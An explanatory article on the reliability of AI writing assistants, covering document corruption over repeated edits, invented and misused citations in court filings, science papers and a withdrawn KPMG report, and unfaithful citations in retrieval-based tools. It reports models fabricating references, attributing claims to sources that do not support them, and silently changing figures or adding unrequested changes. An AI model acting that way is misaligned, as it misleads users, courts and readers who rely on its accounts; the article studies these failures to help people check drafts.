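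All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, the documents had lost half of their content on average by this measure, and about 25% with the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% at the end. Python code was the only field for which most models (17 of the 19) were ready. Gemini, the best model overall, was ready for 11 of the 52 fields.

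Letters and reports are probably among the harder documents to edit without introducing errors. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, natural prose degraded more than repetitive or heavily structured text. The average score was 97.3% in science and engineering and 89.9% in everyday fields.

Longer documents degraded more, and the gap widened with every round. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 had kept 97.3% of a document of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% of one ten times as long. After 20, it had kept 91.4% and 59.9%. The caseworker's two pages are at the safer end of this range, though the test used lists of entries, which are easier than prose. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

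Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about six points on average.

### When the damage occurs

If a model lost the same share of what remained in every round trip, its score after n round trips would be rⁿ, where r is its score after the first one. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip, so at that rate it would have kept 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten. It actually kept 80.9%. The table shows the same comparison for four other models.

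| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 if the rate were constant | Runs with at least one drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 | 71.5% |

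The loss slows in later interactions. Gemini lost 16.1 points in the first 12 and only 3 in the last eight. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones, and repetition does less harm. When Laban and colleagues ran a single pair of edits ten times, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1%, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the edits varied. Content already lost also cannot be lost again. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that the models became more careful. It may not carry over to real drafting, because someone revising a report seldom makes the same request ten times. The loss also continued in longer runs, where GPT-5.4 fell below 60% after 100 interactions.

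The early scores also predict the later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

In individual runs, a model would return a nearly perfect document for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Such drops made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model, although the averages look like a steady accumulation of small errors. With Gemini, 62% of runs never had such a drop, and the averages in the paper imply that the remaining runs lost around 50 points each this way. Finding nothing wrong in the third version therefore gives a user little reason to trust the fourth.

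A document can suffer a large drop without getting shorter, so its length is no evidence that it is intact. With the weakest models, most of the damage was missing content. With the two Claude models, only about a quarter of the damage was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong.

The experiment scores the document only after a full round trip, so it cannot show whether an expense missing from the ledger was lost in the split or the merge. Halving the loss per round trip would not reliably give the loss per edit. A high score also does not prove that the first edit was good, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. A model that judged a sample of the steps rated about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models performed.

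### How far the result applies

In DELEGATE-52, nobody read or corrected the text between steps. A caseworker who notices after the second revision that 11 flats have become 17 will correct the number before it carries into later drafts. On the other hand, every instruction in the test was complete and precise, so the test doesn't measure the additional losses that occur when a user gives instructions in pieces.

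The sharpest objection was about the tools. In Hacker News' *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion among programmers, the user simonw pointed out that reading a file and writing it back still sends the whole text through the model. Good coding assistants have commands that replace or insert a single passage, but the test set-up did not include them. This is a strong objection to any claim that tools in general don't help, but a weaker one to the main result, because the models could have made local replacements by running code. GPT-5.4 edited only by running code on 45% of tasks and only by writing out files on 49%.

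Microsoft's researchers largely accept the point. Their *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, posted in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set-up and says that production systems can reduce the damage through checking steps and specialised tools. It gives no figures for the reduction.

The models are also out of date. GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released some 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so today's models would probably do considerably better, though there appears to be no published rerun. The nearest recent evidence is *AVCodeEdit* (November 2026), a benchmark in which models edit code that produces audio and video. GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models made three successive changes on 50 tasks. Of the checks on material that should have stayed the same and that had passed at the start, 88% to 92% still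 passed after the third change. Editing such code is very different from revising a letter to the council, but the problem evidently persists in models newer than those in DELEGATE-52. *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark of assistants that work on documents in their native file formats, likewise reports much worse performance on long tasks and on tasks that require preserving a document's structure.

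### The risk in a local edit

Asking the assistant to make small edits and leave everything else alone helps somewhat. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines how five frontier models repair nearly correct programs. In the most excessive cases, the models typically replaced whole mechanisms or added unrequested defensive checks. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the original code reduced this. The student essays show that such an instruction is not enough by itself, at least with smaller models.

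A local edit can also make a draft inconsistent. Suppose the caseworker learns that the survey covered 42 flats and has the assistant correct the figure only in the opening paragraph. The letter then gives 42 at the top and "11 of the 40 flats" below.

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) measured how often models make all the changes that a single edit requires. A model first built up a record, such as an itinerary, invoice or project schedule, in conversation with a user. The user then asked for one local change, and the model had to make every other change that followed from it and no more. Six small and mid-sized models, given both the record and the conversation, got between 68.3% and 93% of the revisions completely right. When they failed, they mostly changed too little. Having a model review its own revision helped modestly. Generating several revisions and having the model choose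 one usually worked better.

Those records consist of labelled fields, which make the links easier to find than they are in prose. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editing system that maps which parts of a document depend on one another and uses the map to choose what to show the model for each edit. Without such a system, the caseworker can ask, before any editing starts, for a list of every sentence that depends on the number of flats. The list may be incomplete, so it is sensible to search for "40" as well.

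### Marked changes, saved versions and locks

Marked changes are the most useful protection for most people. A word processor's compare function marks each insertion and deletion between the old text and the new. It matches characters, so it will show that "11" has become "17" even if the assistant's reply doesn't mention the change. An assistant's own summary of its changes is no substitute because, like its list of assumptions, it can be incomplete.

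Comparing the two versions is no longer useful when the assistant has rewritten everything, because nearly every line is marked as changed. Contributors to the Hacker News discussion recommend having the model propose changes that the user can accept or reject, in prose as well as in code. If a full rewrite is unavoidable, the user can list the numbers, names, dates and hedging words such as "suspected" in the old version and look for each in the new one.

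A user who has approved ten small sets of changes may not notice their combined effect. If earlier versions were saved, the user can compare the latest text with the last version that somebody read in full.

Saved copies are also the safest way to undo a bad revision. Half of the interactions in DELEGATE-52 were requests to reverse an earlier edit, which is also what a user requests by typing "change it back." Opening a saved copy restores the text without using the model. *PatchWrite* (2026) automates this for scientific manuscripts. The software keeps a small edit only if the document passes its checks, and otherwise returns to the last good version. There is no equivalent test for a letter, so a person has to decide which version was good.

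Locking a passage prevents changes instead of revealing them. Other software has to enforce the lock, because "Don't touch paragraph four" is only an instruction to the model. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for documents in LaTeX, a format common in science. Before each edit, the system generates a contract that specifies the document version, the files the model may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and the fragments that must stay exactly the same. For a new title, the contract might allow two changed lines and protect the author's name. The software rejects any edit that breaks the contract.

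Chen and colleagues compared several editing methods on 30 tasks, using three small models. They planted a fault in each task, for instance by altering text after the model had edited it.

| Way of editing | Successful runs | Planted faults in the final document |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace a passage, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Replace a passage after checking its old content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
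| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract that a second model reviewed | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The researchers treat these figures as descriptive because one run failed during set-up. Since they planted the faults, the table does not show how often an ordinary edit goes wrong, but it does suggest that even a local edit can be unsafe. In a separate test, Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, merged the edits without conflict in 176 of 180 runs but let 123 planted faults through.

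A lock can also be too strict. In an earlier round of tests, contracts written by people led to slightly fewer completed edits than contracts written by models. A lock also preserves a sentence whether or not it is still true. If the caseworker locks "11 of the 40 flats" and the survey turns out to cover 42, the wrong total stays in the draft.

Anyone can keep the rest of the letter unchanged by pasting only the paragraph that needs work into the chat and putting the result back by hand. But the assistant then lacks the rest of the letter as context, so the revised paragraph may contradict it.

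### Recording which request caused which change

Comparing versions shows that 11 became 17, but not why. If a colleague finds the figure two weeks later, the explanation may be in a long chat that only the caseworker can open, or the caseworker may have typed the 17.

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a system called Reactant that keeps this information. The writer puts a short tag, such as a request to shorten a passage, beside that passage in the document and can mark exact words that must stay. An assistant handles the tags one at a time. For each tag, the software saves the request and the text before and after it. The assistant must also declare which words it added, deleted or transformed, and the software checks that these changes turn the old text into the new. A reader can later click on a word to see the request that introduced it. Changes made outside the system, including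 the writer's own typing, appear without a recorded request.

Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about Reactant. The introduction had gone through 62 recorded states, with 38 completed requests to two assistants. One phrase, "faster editing", could be traced to a request to remove the name of a cited system and relate the point to earlier findings. Before that request, the text had described the system by name.

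There is little evidence that such records help writers. Three experienced researchers used Reactant for more than four months, making at least 100 requests each, and told Xiao about it in informal conversations. One was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student and used the record to trace it to an instruction that was too vague, which had also caused the assistant to change a second file. Another compared versions several requests apart to see the combined effect of those requests. The third usually asked an assistant to explain a sentence's history and then checked the answer against the record. Xiao did not compare Reactant with ordinary chat or marked changes, so it is unknown whether such records reduce errors in a finished text.

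The software also checks only that the record matches the text, so a false sentence can pass. Reactant works only on plain-text files, so the caseworker can't use it with a word processor. The caseworker can get part of the benefit by making one request at a time, saving the letter after each, and pasting the request into a comment beside the change.

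## Asking for references: invented, mismatched and misused sources

The caseworker claims in the letter that damp makes children ill, and the council may take that more seriously if research supports it. So the caseworker types, "Add five studies that support this." The assistant returns the letter with five references, each with authors, a title, a journal and a year.

References are easy to invent because their form is regular. A US lawyer would cite a court decision as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The names are the parties. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, the relevant passage is on page 767, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. A model trained on many such citations will reliably put two names, a volume number and a page number in the right places. But the form does not determine which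 numbers belong to which names, and for an obscure case the training text may contain that information only once or twice.

The parts of an invented reference can also come from real works. A model can attach one paper's authors to another's title, or shorten a real title into one that no work has. Each part then looks familiar, even to someone who knows the field.

The wording of the request adds to the problem. A user who asks for "five studies that support this" assumes that five exist, just as the user who asked "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" assumed a deadline. If there are only three good studies, the assistant can supply five only by overstating what other studies show or by inventing studies. This fits Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in models trained to follow instructions.

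### Five kinds of citation error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors they found in US court filings into five types. The table lists them roughly in order of the work needed to catch them.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Search for the name |
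| Name mismatch | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, supposedly a Pennsylvania state case, with the number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case in New York. | Look up the number and compare the names |
| Wrong page | A citation gives page 511 of a decision, but the passage is on page 514. | Open the decision at that page |
| Altered quotation | A plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* as referring to "the inherent power to police themselves". The quotation is not in the decision. | Search the decision for the exact words |
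| Misstated content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision contains no such rule. | Read the decision and understand it |

The researchers created the wrong-page example by changing a number in a real brief. The other four come from filings. The order assumes that the checker has a copy with the official page numbers. Many free copies lack them, so automatic citation checkers did worst on wrong page numbers.

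An altered quotation can be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions", which means the same thing. Misstated content is more dangerous because it changes what the law appears to be, while the citation itself looks correct.

People make some of these errors without AI. In briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues found *Fuentes v. Shevin* misspelled as *Fuentes v. Shervin*, several wrong volume numbers, and a quotation that replaced the court's "so abstract and sweeping" with "so theoretical and broad". One wrong digit is therefore weak evidence that an assistant invented the citation.

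Misused sources are common in court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 such matters by 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

A citation with none of the five errors can still mislead. The appeal memo cited the 30-day rule correctly, but the rule did not apply to that client.

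### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked out prompts that could have produced them, to see whether newer models invent fewer cases. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation not to waive a plaintiff's court fees. It describes the plaintiff's finances and includes the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

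They gave 92 such prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers were likely to use it. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up every one in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and Westlaw, a subscription service.

A citation counted as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the number. One draft, for example, cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that citation is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated rulings did not count, so the share of faulty citations must be higher.

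About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but its cause is less clear. Newer models cite less famous cases, which should be harder to reproduce correctly, but the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and included the version with the lowest error rate.

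I would not treat 6.57% as the rate for ordinary legal drafting today. The prompts came from filings in which an assistant had already failed, which probably makes them harder than average. The experiment also doesn't cover the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families, which OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1. In OpenAI's own tests, these models made far fewer factual errors, and the Stanford study mentioned earlier found that the newest models almost never invent references. The experiment does show that a newer model can be worse at this than an older one.

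A lower hallucination rate does not necessarily mean less checking. If each prompt produced one document, the drafts contained about 11 citations on average. If errors are independent, such a draft has a 13% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case at a rate of 1.23%, and a 53% chance at 6.57%.

Newer models also put more citations in each document. Suppose an older model cites five cases per document and gets 4% of its citations wrong, while a newer one cites 20 and gets 2% wrong. The error rate halves, but the expected number of bad citations doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 per document. Because the bad citations look like the rest, the person checking the draft has to look up all 20 cases instead of five.

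Each of those checks can also take longer, because an experienced lawyer may recognise a landmark case at once but has to look up an obscure one. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A failed search doesn't prove that a citation is invented, either. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from real appeal briefs, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of these used numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search.

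When the person who files a document doesn't check its references, the opposing lawyers, the law clerks and the judge have to do it, which is one reason courts have begun to impose sanctions. Easier drafting may also lead people to file more documents, so the total amount of checking could grow even if every model improved.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that scientific papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated references. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology.

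The researchers searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues of research and found 95.1% of them. A language model then helped remove references to non-academic material and correct titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% of references unmatched, which the researchers looked for in Google Scholar.

Some real works are missing from every catalogue, so an unmatched title is not proof of invention. The researchers therefore didn't label individual references as fake. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before AI assistants came into wide use. In simplified form, the estimate is:

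hallucinated references = N × (u − u₀)

N is the number of references, u is the current unmatched share, and u₀ is the earlier unmatched share. If a collection has a million references and the unmatched share has risen from 0.7% to 1%, the estimate is 3,000.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. That comes to 12,738 hallucinated references that month. The data end in August, so the figure for the whole year assumes that the trend continued until December.

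Zhao and colleagues rightly call the estimate conservative. It covers only four collections and only titles that do not exist. It leaves out real papers cited for claims they do not make, which the researchers expect to be more common. The matching also tolerates spelling and formatting errors. In the last step, a title could count as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors have copied may have passed. Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

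The link to AI is inferred from timing and writing style. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more hallucinated references, though the correlation is only moderate (0.44). Still, it is hard to think of another cause for such a steep rise in four separate collections.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss a false reference. If one reference in a list of 40 is false, someone who checks three at random has a 7.5% chance of finding it.

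Later checks miss most non-existent references too. About 79% of those in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

A famous author's name doesn't show that a reference is real either. Real people named as authors in hallucinated references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. If the assistant gives the caseworker a study of damp and asthma under a leading lung specialist's name, it needs checking as much as any other.

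### When the right source is missing

An assistant could avoid many of these errors by reporting that it found no suitable source. Demir tested whether models do this, using CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from US court opinions. Each question contains a passage that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's ruling removed, and the model must pick the right description from five options.

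Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better only in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. After Demir replaced the right description of that ruling, all six text-generating models in the test chose a description from a different case.

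He compared those six with four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Type | Picked a ruling when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text-generating | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text-generating | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Text-generating | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text-generating | 67.1% | 2.8% |
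| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text-generating | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text-generating | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |

The replacement rulings were about as similar to the removed ones as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options are. Gemini picks the right ruling 88% of the time in the original test, so it can usually reject such options when a better one is available. When the right ruling was missing, it picked a wrong one in more than a third of cases.

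Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right ruling about a quarter of the time. Using two models together gave a better balance. On the questions Demir set aside for this comparison, Gemini alone picked a wrong ruling 18.4% of the time. When he accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right ruling was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

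Whether the pair is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary look-up. Per hundred questions, Gemini alone leads to 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary look-ups, while the pair leads to 9.4 and 12.7. The pair is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary look-up. For a letter or brief that goes out under someone's name, the ratio is surely much higher than that.

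Picking from a list is easier to measure than drafting, but it is quite a different task. The text-generating models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, so stronger models may do better. On the other hand, the test offered "none" as an explicit answer, which a request for five supporting studies does not. An assistant writing freely can also invent a source, which was impossible in this test.

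### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One section gives country-by-country examples of companies using AI, and all 45 of the report's references belong to that section. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* audits those references. The article promotes the company's software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so the company gains from alarming results. But GPTZero published its verdict on every reference and a possible match for nearly all of them, so readers can repeat most of the work. The Financial Times also confirmed several of the false passages.

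The audit checks whether each reference points to a real source and whether that source supports the text. The table combines both sets of results.

| Verdict on the reference | Number | Source supports the text | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real source | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure, usually because the title is wrong | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
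| Too vague to trace | 12 | – | – | – |

City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* repeats GPTZero's finding that 40 of the 45 titles cited in the KPMG report are fake. Most of these are paraphrases of real titles, not references to sources that don't exist. For example, the report cites "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT", but the article by the carmaker Škoda is called "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities". GPTZero counts such a reference as hallucinated, although a careful editor could correct it in a minute. GPTZero found a likely source for 33 of the references and did not show that the other 12 have none.

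More seriously, 14 of those 33 sources do not support the text, and another seven support it only partly. The report says the Austrian electricity company Verbund uses AI agents to analyse data in real time, but the likely source, a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, does not mention AI agents. The source cited for claims about AI agents at a Japanese railway is a 2019 press release that does not mention AI at all. The "agents" in the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN are human employees.

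Several organisations rejected what KPMG had written about them, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting. The bank UBS called the claim that it uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said the description of its journey-planning agents was "not accurate", and Transport for London called a passage about managing congestion "misleading". KPMG also wrote that NHS Greater Manchester uses AI agents to predict readmissions and triage patients. A spokesperson said this "doesn't really align" with the press release that seemed to be its source. GPTZero identifies that release as one about diagnosing lung cancer.

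The UBS reference is one of the five that GPTZero accepted as real. Its title matches a real magazine article and only the author is wrong, so someone who checked just whether the source existed would have approved it.

GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool to find companies using agentic AI in each market. If a market has no good examples, the closest available source takes the place of the missing one, as in Demir's test. For example, the search may return a page about a company that has invested in an AI start-up. The model then writes up that company as an example, adds AI agents to match the request and cites the page.

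This explanation fits the errors in the references, which repeatedly paraphrase titles and name an article's subject as its author. A person would be unlikely to do this so consistently. But the explanation remains a guess, since people also exaggerate case studies. In a statement quoted by City AM, KPMG did not explain how the errors arose. It said it "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously", was reviewing the circumstances, and expected its people to follow guidelines that include human checks of content and sources.

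By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of the report's claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. A new draft that cites KPMG for the claim about UBS could pass all five checks described earlier, because the report was real and contained the claim. To find the error, the reader would have to look up KPMG's own source or ask UBS.

GPTZero has since reported similar problems in publications by Accenture and in four reports from PwC Middle East. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes the PwC case.

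### A better way to ask

The caseworker can start by dropping the number and the word "support". A better request is "What research is there on damp housing and children's health, including any that finds no effect? If you can't find any, say so." This wording makes it acceptable to return two studies or none. It is no guarantee, since the models in Demir's test often did not use an explicit "none" option.

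Separating the search for sources from the writing also helps. The caseworker can ask for candidates, open each one, keep the relevant ones and paste the useful passages into the chat. The assistant then has those passages in its context when it writes, though it can still misstate them. Tools that search before they cite automate part of this, but they choose the passages themselves.

For each reference, the caseworker can also ask for the sentence that supports the claim and its page number. The assistant may invent these too, but searching a document for an exact sentence takes seconds, whereas judging whether a whole paper supports a claim can take an hour. If the assistant can't find a source, it should leave a visible "[source needed]" in the draft. If the caseworker also can't find one, they should weaken or remove the claim about children's health.

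## Reading the citations: what a source link proves and what it does not

Tools that search before they cite avoid many invented references, because they can link to documents that exist. Suppose the caseworker uploads the damp survey, a review of health research and the council's housing policy, and asks for a letter based only on these three files. This is called a grounded draft, meaning a text meant to rest only on supplied or retrieved documents. The letter comes back with a number after each sentence that links to one of the files. A working link shows that the file exists, but not that it supports the sentence or that the assistant used it to write the sentence.

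### How a citation gets onto the page

Most of these tools retrieve text before the model writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits documents into passages, finds those that most resemble the request, and gives them to the model. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for example, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, retrieved 30 for each question, ranked them again and gave the model the top five.

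The model does not receive the other passages. If a rule is in one passage and its exception is in the next, as with the appeal deadline, the search may find only the rule. The draft can then cite the rule correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Once the model has its passages, developers have three main ways to get citations into the text. The simplest is to have the model insert markers as it drafts. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends that the model write only a short marker, such as "turn0file1", which ordinary software then turns into a link. The marker can stand for a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because line numbers are harder for models to cite and a link to a whole document is imprecise.

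The model generates these citation labels token by token, so it can produce one that belongs to no document. OpenAI's sample instructions forbid this, and the company advises developers to validate citations before users see them. This check catches invented labels, but not a real label attached to the wrong sentence.

A second process can instead add the citations after the model has finished. Google's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares each sentence of a text with a set of passages. It cites a passage only if its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.6 by default, and the passages must support the whole sentence. In one of Google's examples, the passages describe the film *Titanic*, and the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although Winslet did star in the film. A missing citation is a useful warning to the reader, but it does not show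 which part of the sentence is wrong.

The matching can also fail. In another of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" seems to cite a passage that does not mention the year, even though the other passage does. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but a reader who opened only the cited passage would find no support for the date.

The third way is for software to return the exact passage, as Anthropic's *Citations* explains for Claude. The software divides the documents into sentences, and the model indicates in a standard format which of them support a claim. The software then copies those sentences from the file and returns them with their location, so the model cannot change the wording.

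In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. The November version omits that phrase and warns developers who extract data that a value may come back without a citation. A valid pointer shows only that the passage exists at that place in the file. The feature cannot cite images or scanned pages without readable text, so it cannot cite the caseworker's survey if the survey is such a scan.

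| How the citation arises | What the method can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a label, and software looks it up | A link to a document outside the supplied set | The label belongs to the wrong document, or the document does not support the sentence |
| A second process matches finished sentences to passages | Most citations on sentences that no passage fully supports | The process picks the wrong passage |
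| Software copies the cited passage from the file | An invented document or altered wording in the cited passage | The passage is genuine but does not support the sentence |

Citations differ between products. OpenAI's file citations give the file's name and the citation's place in the answer, but no passage from the file. If the file is a 60-page report, the reader has to find the relevant passage. Web searches usually produce links to whole pages. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, answers based on a search include these links by default.

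The sample program in Google's documentation for its search tool prints a link to Al Jazeera and, below it, the words "Cited text: Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final." The program takes that sentence from the model's answer, not from Al Jazeera's article. If a product displayed citations this way, a user could easily quote the model's words and attribute them to Al Jazeera.

### Citation precision and recall

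Researchers use two measures to grade the citations in a text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation:

precision = supporting citations / all citations

recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements

Suppose one paragraph of the caseworker's letter contains six statements.

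| Statement | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors saw mould in 11 of the 40 flats. | Survey | Yes |
| Infants live in three of the flats. | Survey | Yes |
| Asthma is more common among children in damp homes. | Health review and council policy | The review does, the policy does not |
| Repairs would halve these children's hospital visits. | Health review | No |
| The damp comes from a leaking roof. | None | – |
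| The council must reply within 14 days. | None | – |

Three of the paragraph's five citations support their statements, so precision is 60%. Three of its six statements have a supporting citation, so recall is 50%.

If the caseworker deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 50%. The paragraph is no more accurate, because it still contains the claim about hospital visits. A tool can therefore achieve high precision by citing only the easiest statements, and a developer who reports precision without recall leaves out the share of statements that the citations support.

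Both measures also give every statement the same weight. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to the question of how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. It had citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which told the reader almost nothing new, but none on "three months", which was what the user had asked for. Citations like these can raise the average even when the most important fact has no source.

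Evaluators often use another model to judge whether a cited passage implies a statement, and that model can be wrong. Even perfect citation scores would not show that the statements are true, because a sentence that repeats a miscounted number from a survey still has a correct citation.

### Finding the answer or finding a page that agrees

A cited source can support a sentence without having been used to write it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which any large model has learned to answer from its training text. If a search returns one document that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife, the model could cite the first without having used it to produce the answer.

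A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to produce it. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is both. But the model may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the first document because it gives the same answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation is correct but not faithful. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither.

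The two correct citations look identical in the answer, so readers cannot tell them apart. Researchers can do so only by changing something and seeing how the model responds.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions and cite its sources. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase alone does not support any claim, so the model should not cite that document for it. They asked the question again with the altered document in the context.

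The original statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Of those answers, the model cited the altered document in 12% when the researchers had picked the document at random, 57% when the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which is more than the test supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation under the conditions most likely to attract one, so it does not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the relevant documents may also have partly supported the answer before anyone altered them. And a model could read the answer in one document and then choose what to cite by matching words, which would produce the same result without any recall from training. The experiment shows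 that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

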